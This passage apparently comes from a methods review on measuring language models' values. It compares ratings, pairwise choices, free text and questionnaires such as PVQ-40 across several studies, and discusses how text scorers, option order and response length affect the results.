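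The family survey doesn't have this flaw, because the model was instructed in each repeated prompt to answer as one randomly selected participant. The gap between repeated sampling and stated proportions was even larger in this survey. With all countries pooled, GPT-4.1's distance on the 36 questions with fixed options fell from .52 with repeated sampling to .13 with stated proportions, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from .55 to .24. Giving Llama the descriptions of 500 real respondents per country, much as Ahnert and colleagues did, reduced its distance only to .37, and its predictions for individual people had a correlation of just .28 with their answers. The survey data came out after both models' training ended, so they can't have memorised the answers.

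Repeated sampling is much better at predicting people's average ratings. Across the scenarios, the models' own ratings correlated at .93 to .97 with people's mean ratings. A model's rating can therefore be a good forecast of the average person's, but repeating it 500 times gives little information about how much people disagree.

The models also rated their confidence in their own ratings. GPT-5 gave lower confidence ratings for scenarios on which people disagreed more (a correlation of −.44 with the spread of human ratings), but its confidence was unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average (−.02). A confidence question therefore gives a rough indication of which items are contested, but not of how close the model's answers are to the human average.

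### Running several methods on one questionnaire

Ahnert and colleagues ran their experiment with QSTN, a free Python package that also has a no-code interface. A researcher loads a questionnaire, and the software writes the prompts, runs the model and extracts the answers. A basic run takes three function calls. The extraction method is a setting, so researchers can use token probabilities, restricted choice, verbalised distributions and open-ended classification on the same items. The package can also reverse or relabel the options, remove "don't know" and add or remove a middle category. It does not yet support base models.

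Another setting controls whether the model sees each question in a separate prompt, the questions one at a time in a single conversation, or the whole list at once. *QSTN* tests this on 16 questions that use a 0-to-100 scale to measure how warmly Americans feel towards groups such as Christians or immigrants. For Llama 3.3 70B, showing the whole list brought the predicted distributions about 8% closer to those of real groups than separate prompts did, and took less than half the time. Its ratings of gays and lesbians moved towards the neutral middle, where many human ratings were. The smallest Gemma model did best with separate prompts, even though only the respondent's description then links their answers to different questions.

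## Ratings, choices and free text on the same 5,144 situations

Studies that compare formats often change the questions too, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked models about the same 5,144 situations using ratings, choices between pairs of responses, and free text. In one situation, GLM-4.7 Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. In the paired choices, it preferred a different response in all eight comparisons. Its free-text answer recommended a divorce lawyer and a plan.

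The situations come from four existing sets: 3,000 AIRiskDilemmas, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, the 680 high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios, and 104 real questions from chatbot users and people seeking advice (Value Portrait). Each Value Portrait question has five ready-made responses, and the other situations have two each.

In the rating format, the model received one response at a time and rated how similar the response was to its own thoughts, using one of six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the choice format, it received two responses labelled A and B, in both orders, and had to choose one, answering in a fixed data format. In the free-text format, it received no responses and wrote a short answer about what should be done and why. The questions also differ in meaning, since a response can resemble a model's thoughts without being what the model would recommend.

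### Missing replies stay missing

Chetvergov and colleagues tested 35 configurations of open-weight models, 20 instruction-tuned and 15 base, at temperature 0. For ratings and choices, they accepted only replies in exactly the required form and recorded all others as missing.

The instruction-tuned Ministral 3 14B gave a valid rating every time but never a valid choice. The MoralChoice rule replaces missing answers with .50, so it would have made this model look perfectly undecided.

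Chetvergov and colleagues counted a result as supported only if it had at least 80% valid coverage and at least 80 usable situations in each of the four sets. The result also had to hold after a correction for testing many models, go in the same direction in at least three sets, and keep its direction when they left out any one set.

Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices for a comparison, and 16 of those were instruction-tuned. The results on ratings and choices therefore mostly describe models that follow format instructions well.

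### Do ratings predict choices?

For each pair of responses, a model scored 1 if it chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. With $\bar s_b$ as the average score in set $b$, the effect is

$$\Delta=\frac14\sum_{b=1}^{4}\left(\bar s_b-0.5\right)$$

so that the 104 Value Portrait situations count as much as the 3,000 AIRiskDilemmas. The effect was positive in all 17 configurations and in every set. Ten configurations met every criterion, and the other seven fell short only on coverage.

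The median effect among the ten was .228, which corresponds to choosing the higher-rated response about 73% of the time. The strongest result was 86%, for Qwen3.6 27B. Ties pull these percentages towards 50%. If 40% of the pairs were tied, for example, a model with the median score would have followed its ratings in 88% of the rest.

Option order affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten favoured "A" and eight favoured "B". Ministral 8B chose "A" about 66% of the time and Llama 3 8B about 39%. The direction differed even within the Qwen2.5 series, where the 7B model favoured "A" and the 14B coding model favoured "B".

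In another test, each model chose between its own earlier free-text answer and each ready-made response, again in both orders. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the other response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 eligible configurations preferred their own answers, with a median score of .79. For example, a model would score .79 if it chose its own answer both times in 85% of comparisons, chose the other response both times in 6%, and changed its choice with the order in 9%.

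This is good evidence that the models recognise or like something about their own replies, but not necessarily the values in them. They may prefer a free answer because it can add conditions or combine two courses of action, whereas the ready-made responses to a dilemma usually commit to one. They may also prefer their own style of writing.

### Ten values

To compare free text with ratings and choices, Chetvergov and colleagues described all three in terms of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. These values extend beyond morality and include ambition and pleasure as well as care for others. The table gives each value's rank in the three formats and on the *Portrait Values Questionnaire* (PVQ-40), in which respondents read 40 descriptions of people and answer "How much like you is this person?" for each. Each column's ranks come from average scores over the configurations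 with usable data for that column, so the columns cover somewhat different models.

| Value | Meaning | PVQ-40 | Ratings | Choices | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
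| Security | Safety and stability | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural or religious customs | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

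Conformity comes ninth on the questionnaire and first in the ratings, while universalism falls from second on the questionnaire to ninth in free text.

The main method scores a text for these values in two steps. One model extracts short statements of what the text presents as important, and another, ValueLlama, classifies each statement by whether it is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The result is ten numbers, positive for support and negative for opposition. The ready-made responses must be scored the same way before a rating or choice can be interpreted in terms of values.

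### How similar are the profiles?

Within each configuration, Chetvergov and colleagues correlated the order of the ten values between formats:

| Formats compared | Configurations | Median rank correlation | Range | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | .73 | −.38 to .95 | 14 |
| Ratings and free text | 18 | .43 | −.48 to .66 | 14 |
| Choices and free text | 23 | .50 | .13 to .70 | 23 |

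Two unrelated rankings of ten values have a correlation beyond ±.65 about one time in twenty, so a correlation of .43 or .50 for a single model is weak evidence. No comparison met the coverage rule in any configuration.

The .73 is also less impressive than it looks, because the ratings and choices share the same scored responses. For ratings, the method subtracts the situation's average rating $\bar r$ from each response's rating, then uses the result to weight that response's value scores $v$. For choices, it takes the scores of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. With two responses, the rating profile is

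$$(r_1-\bar r)\,v_1+(r_2-\bar r)\,v_2=\frac{r_1-r_2}{2}\,(v_1-v_2)$$

The two profiles point in exactly the same direction if the model chooses the response it rated higher, and in opposite directions if it chooses the other. In three of the four sets, similar profiles therefore mostly repeat the finding that ratings predict choices, and they would appear even if the value scores were meaningless.

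Free-text answers have their own scores, so comparing them with ratings is more informative. Chetvergov and colleagues measured how much more similar a model's rating and free-text profiles were for the same situation than for two situations picked at random from the same set. The median gain was .07 on a scale where identical profiles have a similarity of 1. The gain was positive in all 18 configurations and statistically distinguishable from zero in 14. What a model rates highly is probably connected to what it writes, but only weakly by this measure.

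### Changing the text scorer

The coverage rule failed largely because of the scorer, ValueLlama, which found no value in 46.9% of the free answers. The researchers treated those answers as missing. They also ran four alternatives to ValueLlama. Three used a DeBERTa classifier, which detects whether a value is present but not whether the text supports it. The fourth, FULCRA, predicts positive or negative scores directly from the text.

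| Scorer | Answers with no value found | Answers with several active values | Highest value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, on extracted statements | 46.9% | 26.4% | Benevolence |
| DeBERTa, on extracted statements | 3.7% | 0.3% | Universalism |
| DeBERTa, on separate sentences | 2.9% | 1.1% | Security |
| DeBERTa, on the whole text | 2.9% | 12.6% | Security |
| FULCRA, on the text | 2.9% | 95.7% | Benevolence |

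The first two rows use the same statements, extracted from the same answers. Changing only the scorer, from ValueLlama to DeBERTa, moved universalism from ninth place to first. The two scorers agreed on an answer's leading value only 29.5% of the time.

Some of the disagreement is legitimate. If a text criticises the pursuit of power, a presence detector should find the value "power" in it, while a scorer that measures support should give that value a negative score. Other differences are harder to defend. When a text mentioned illegality and fear of arrest, direct classification could label it conformity, while classification after extraction could label it security.

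Three people labelled the values in 200 of the free answers, with only moderate agreement (Fleiss's kappa of .415). Chetvergov and colleagues then tested how well each scorer separated the values that most annotators found from the rest, using a measure on which guessing scores .50 and perfect separation scores 1. FULCRA reached .893, though on only 91 of the answers. DeBERTa on extracted statements reached .784 and ValueLlama .585. ValueLlama wasn't trained to detect whether a value is present, which puts it at a disadvantage in this test. But the researchers examined eight cases where ValueLlama detected nothing and DeBERTa detected a strong value, and in all eight the answer explicitly stated a value.

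The scorers also disagreed about the ready-made responses, with correlations of only .11 to .14 between three scorers across all 10,600 responses. Profiles from ratings and choices therefore also depend on the scorer, even though the ratings and choices themselves do not. The small positive link between ratings and free text almost always stayed positive when the scorer changed, but its size and the top-ranked values varied.

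### The questionnaire against free text

PVQ-40 and free text had the lowest correlation in the study, with a median of .0367 over 14 configurations and a range from −.18 to .46. Eight of the 14 correlations were positive. A model's questionnaire profile therefore barely predicted which values the main scorer would find in its writing.

Chetvergov and colleagues consider the near-zero correlation unsurprising, since the questionnaire and the situations have no items in common. Another reason is that the scorer's average for a value depends on how often the value appears as well as how strongly the text supports it. Universalism appeared in only 4.5% of the free answers, so although the text nearly always supported it when it did appear, its average was just .043 (.045 × .956), which put it in ninth place. The questionnaire always raises universalism, because six of its items are about it,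 but a dilemma about a broken promise may give a model no reason to mention nature or humanity at large. The near-zero correlation is therefore partly a result of what the situations were about, and it doesn't show that the models abandon their stated values when they write.

### Questionnaire answers and the probability of real replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, avoided text scorers by using responses already linked to values through human ratings. They took the 520 responses in Value Portrait, which 681 people had rated for similarity to their own thinking. These people had also completed short questionnaires. A response counted as expressing benevolence if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least .3 with people's benevolence scores. Responses could also count towards personality traits such as agreeableness.

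Song and colleagues then calculated the probability that each of eight open models assigned to each response as a reply, without showing the models any options. A value's score was the average log-probability of the responses linked to it. For comparison, the same models answered two value questionnaires, PVQ-40 and the shorter PVQ-21, and two personality questionnaires.

The two value questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of .74. Reply probabilities correlated with the questionnaires at only .31 and .28.

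Even the .31 correlation with PVQ-40 depends on how the researcher handles reply length, because a total log-probability favours shorter replies. When Song and colleagues used the average per token, the correlation fell to −.04. Agreement is low with either method, but the ranking of values from reply probabilities depends on which one is used.

They also tested whether items about the same value received similar scores. They used *eta-squared*, the share of the variation in item scores that comes from differences between values:

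$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_c k_c(\bar x_c-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of item $i$, $\bar x$ is the average over all items, and $\bar x_c$ is the average of the $k_c$ items about value $c$. If the items about each value all get the same score, eta-squared is 1. Labelling the 40 items at random with the ten values would give 9/39, or .23.

Eta-squared averaged .526 across the models on PVQ-40 and .492 on a 44-item personality questionnaire, where the chance level was .09. For reply probabilities, eta-squared was no higher than chance for either values or personality traits. A model that consistently endorsed benevolence on PVQ-40 did not consistently give benevolent replies a higher probability.

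This contrast somewhat overstates the difference between the formats, because the material changed too. When Song and colleagues used people's similarity ratings of the responses instead of the models' probabilities, eta-squared was .084, against a chance level of .023. The responses have some value structure, but much less than questionnaire items. A response's log-probability also depends heavily on its length and wording, which could hide a weak effect of values.

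### When the wording reveals what an item measures

Song and colleagues suspected that models answer consistently on questionnaires because they can identify what the items are about. They asked the models whether a given item measured a given value or trait. The models' average F1 was .69 to .83 on the four questionnaires but only .09 on the Value Portrait situations and responses.

They then rewrote 84 items to make their purpose less obvious. For instance, a conformity item says that people should follow rules even when nobody is watching. In the new version, a person waits at a red light at an empty intersection at 3 a.m. Consistency on the personality questionnaire fell from .492 to .241, with a drop in all eight models. On PVQ-40 it fell from .526 to .432, but only five of the eight models showed a drop, and the overall decline could be chance (p = .078).

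The evidence therefore supports the explanation well for personality but only tentatively for values. Rewriting also makes items more specific, and someone who believes in following rules might still cross an empty road at night. People's answers to the new items could become less consistent for the same reason, so comparing models with people would help show how much of the drop is specific to models.

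Across four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised eta-squared from .417 to .613 on average with the original PVQ-40 items. With the rewritten items, it made almost no difference (.453 and .447). Tuning may teach models which values to endorse when they recognise them.

Many items on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, such as the one asking whether someone was cruel, are at least as transparent. Song and colleagues did not test that questionnaire, but their results add to the reasons Meyer and colleagues gave for distrusting high internal consistency in a model's answers.

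Role-play instructions produced a similar gap between formats. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as a right-wing person, the models' PVQ-40 scores shifted in much the same direction as those of real right-wing respondents (a similarity of .70, where 1 is the same direction and −1 the opposite). Their reply probabilities shifted in roughly the opposite direction (−.69). Over eight such roles, the average similarity was .60 for PVQ-40 scores and −.03 for reply probabilities. A questionnaire given to a model in a role can therefore help predict how a group would answer it, yet be a poor guide to how the model would write in that role.

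### Stable ranks and shifting scores

Didenko and colleagues tested how stable models' answers are within a single format. They used 224 scenarios about cultural values rather than Schwartz's ten values, each offering two legitimate courses of action. Half of the scenarios measure where a model stands between obedience and "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality, and the other half measure where it stands between sacred and secular values. A model's score is the share of its choices that favor the emancipative or secular side.

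To measure whether 20 models kept their order when conditions changed, they used *Kendall's W*. For $n$ models ranked under $m$ conditions, without ties, it is

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $S$ measures how much the models' rank totals differ from one another. W is 1 if the order is always the same, and averages $1/m$ if the rankings are random. Since this baseline depends on the number of conditions, the table gives the equivalent average rank correlation, $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, for which chance is always 0.

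| What changed | Conditions | Models | Rank correlation, emancipative | Rank correlation, secular | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | .65 | .35 | .224 between extremes |
| Topic | 7 | 20 | .59 | .41 | .207 between extremes |
| Language | 2 | 11 | .90 | .79 | .029 and .036 on average |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | .97 | .99 | not significant |

All of these orders agreed more than random rankings would. Only role and topic moved scores by more than 20% of the scale. Models chose the emancipative or secular side 80% of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting as an agent. But each role and topic had its own scenarios, which may explain part of these shifts.

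The ranking changed least at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second on both scales in every role. Among the models in the middle, T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative scale depending on the role, and gpt-oss-120b ranged from 4th to 18th on the secular scale. It is therefore fair to say that the ranking holds across roles for the models at the extremes, but doubtful that it does for most of the others.

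Option order could also explain some of the stability. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed after a pilot that found no substantial effect, although they have no record of the pilot's size. In 91.5% of the scenarios they could classify, the emancipative or secular action was Option 2. Suppose two models have no cultural values, but one picks Option 2 in 70% of cases and the other in 40%. They would score about .67 and .42, and the first would rank higher for every role, topic and language. A preference for Option 2 can't explain why scores vary with the role, but it could help keep the models' ranking the same.

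### Agreement within a format and between formats

Didenko and colleagues cite the .0367 correlation between PVQ-40 and free text as a reason to use only one format. Using one format avoids combining scores that may not belong together, but it doesn't show whether their ranking of models would hold in ratings or free text. All their conditions use the two-option format, so the format's effect on a model's score can be the same in each.

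The two studies also rank different things. Didenko and colleagues rank models on one scale, whereas Chetvergov and colleagues rank ten values within one model. In this invented example, the order of the models is perfectly stable across formats, while the order of the values reverses:

| Model | Care, choices | Security, choices | Care, free text | Security, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .8 | .6 | .5 | .9 |
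| B | .6 | .4 | .3 | .7 |

Model A scores higher than model B in every column, so the formats agree perfectly on the order of the models. But both models put care first when they choose and security first when they write. Checking only the order of the models would miss that the value each one puts first depends on the format.

The results of Song and colleagues show the same problem in real data. Two value questionnaires correlated at .74 with each other, but each correlated at about .3 with reply probabilities. The order of models can also look more stable than the measurements behind it. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked 17 configurations by their consistency across formats, and changing the text scorer hardly affected the ranking (correlations of .966 to .988 with the main version). But every version included the same measure of agreement between ratings and choices, which needs no text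 scorer, so the order could stay almost the same while the scorers gave different results for what individual texts expressed.
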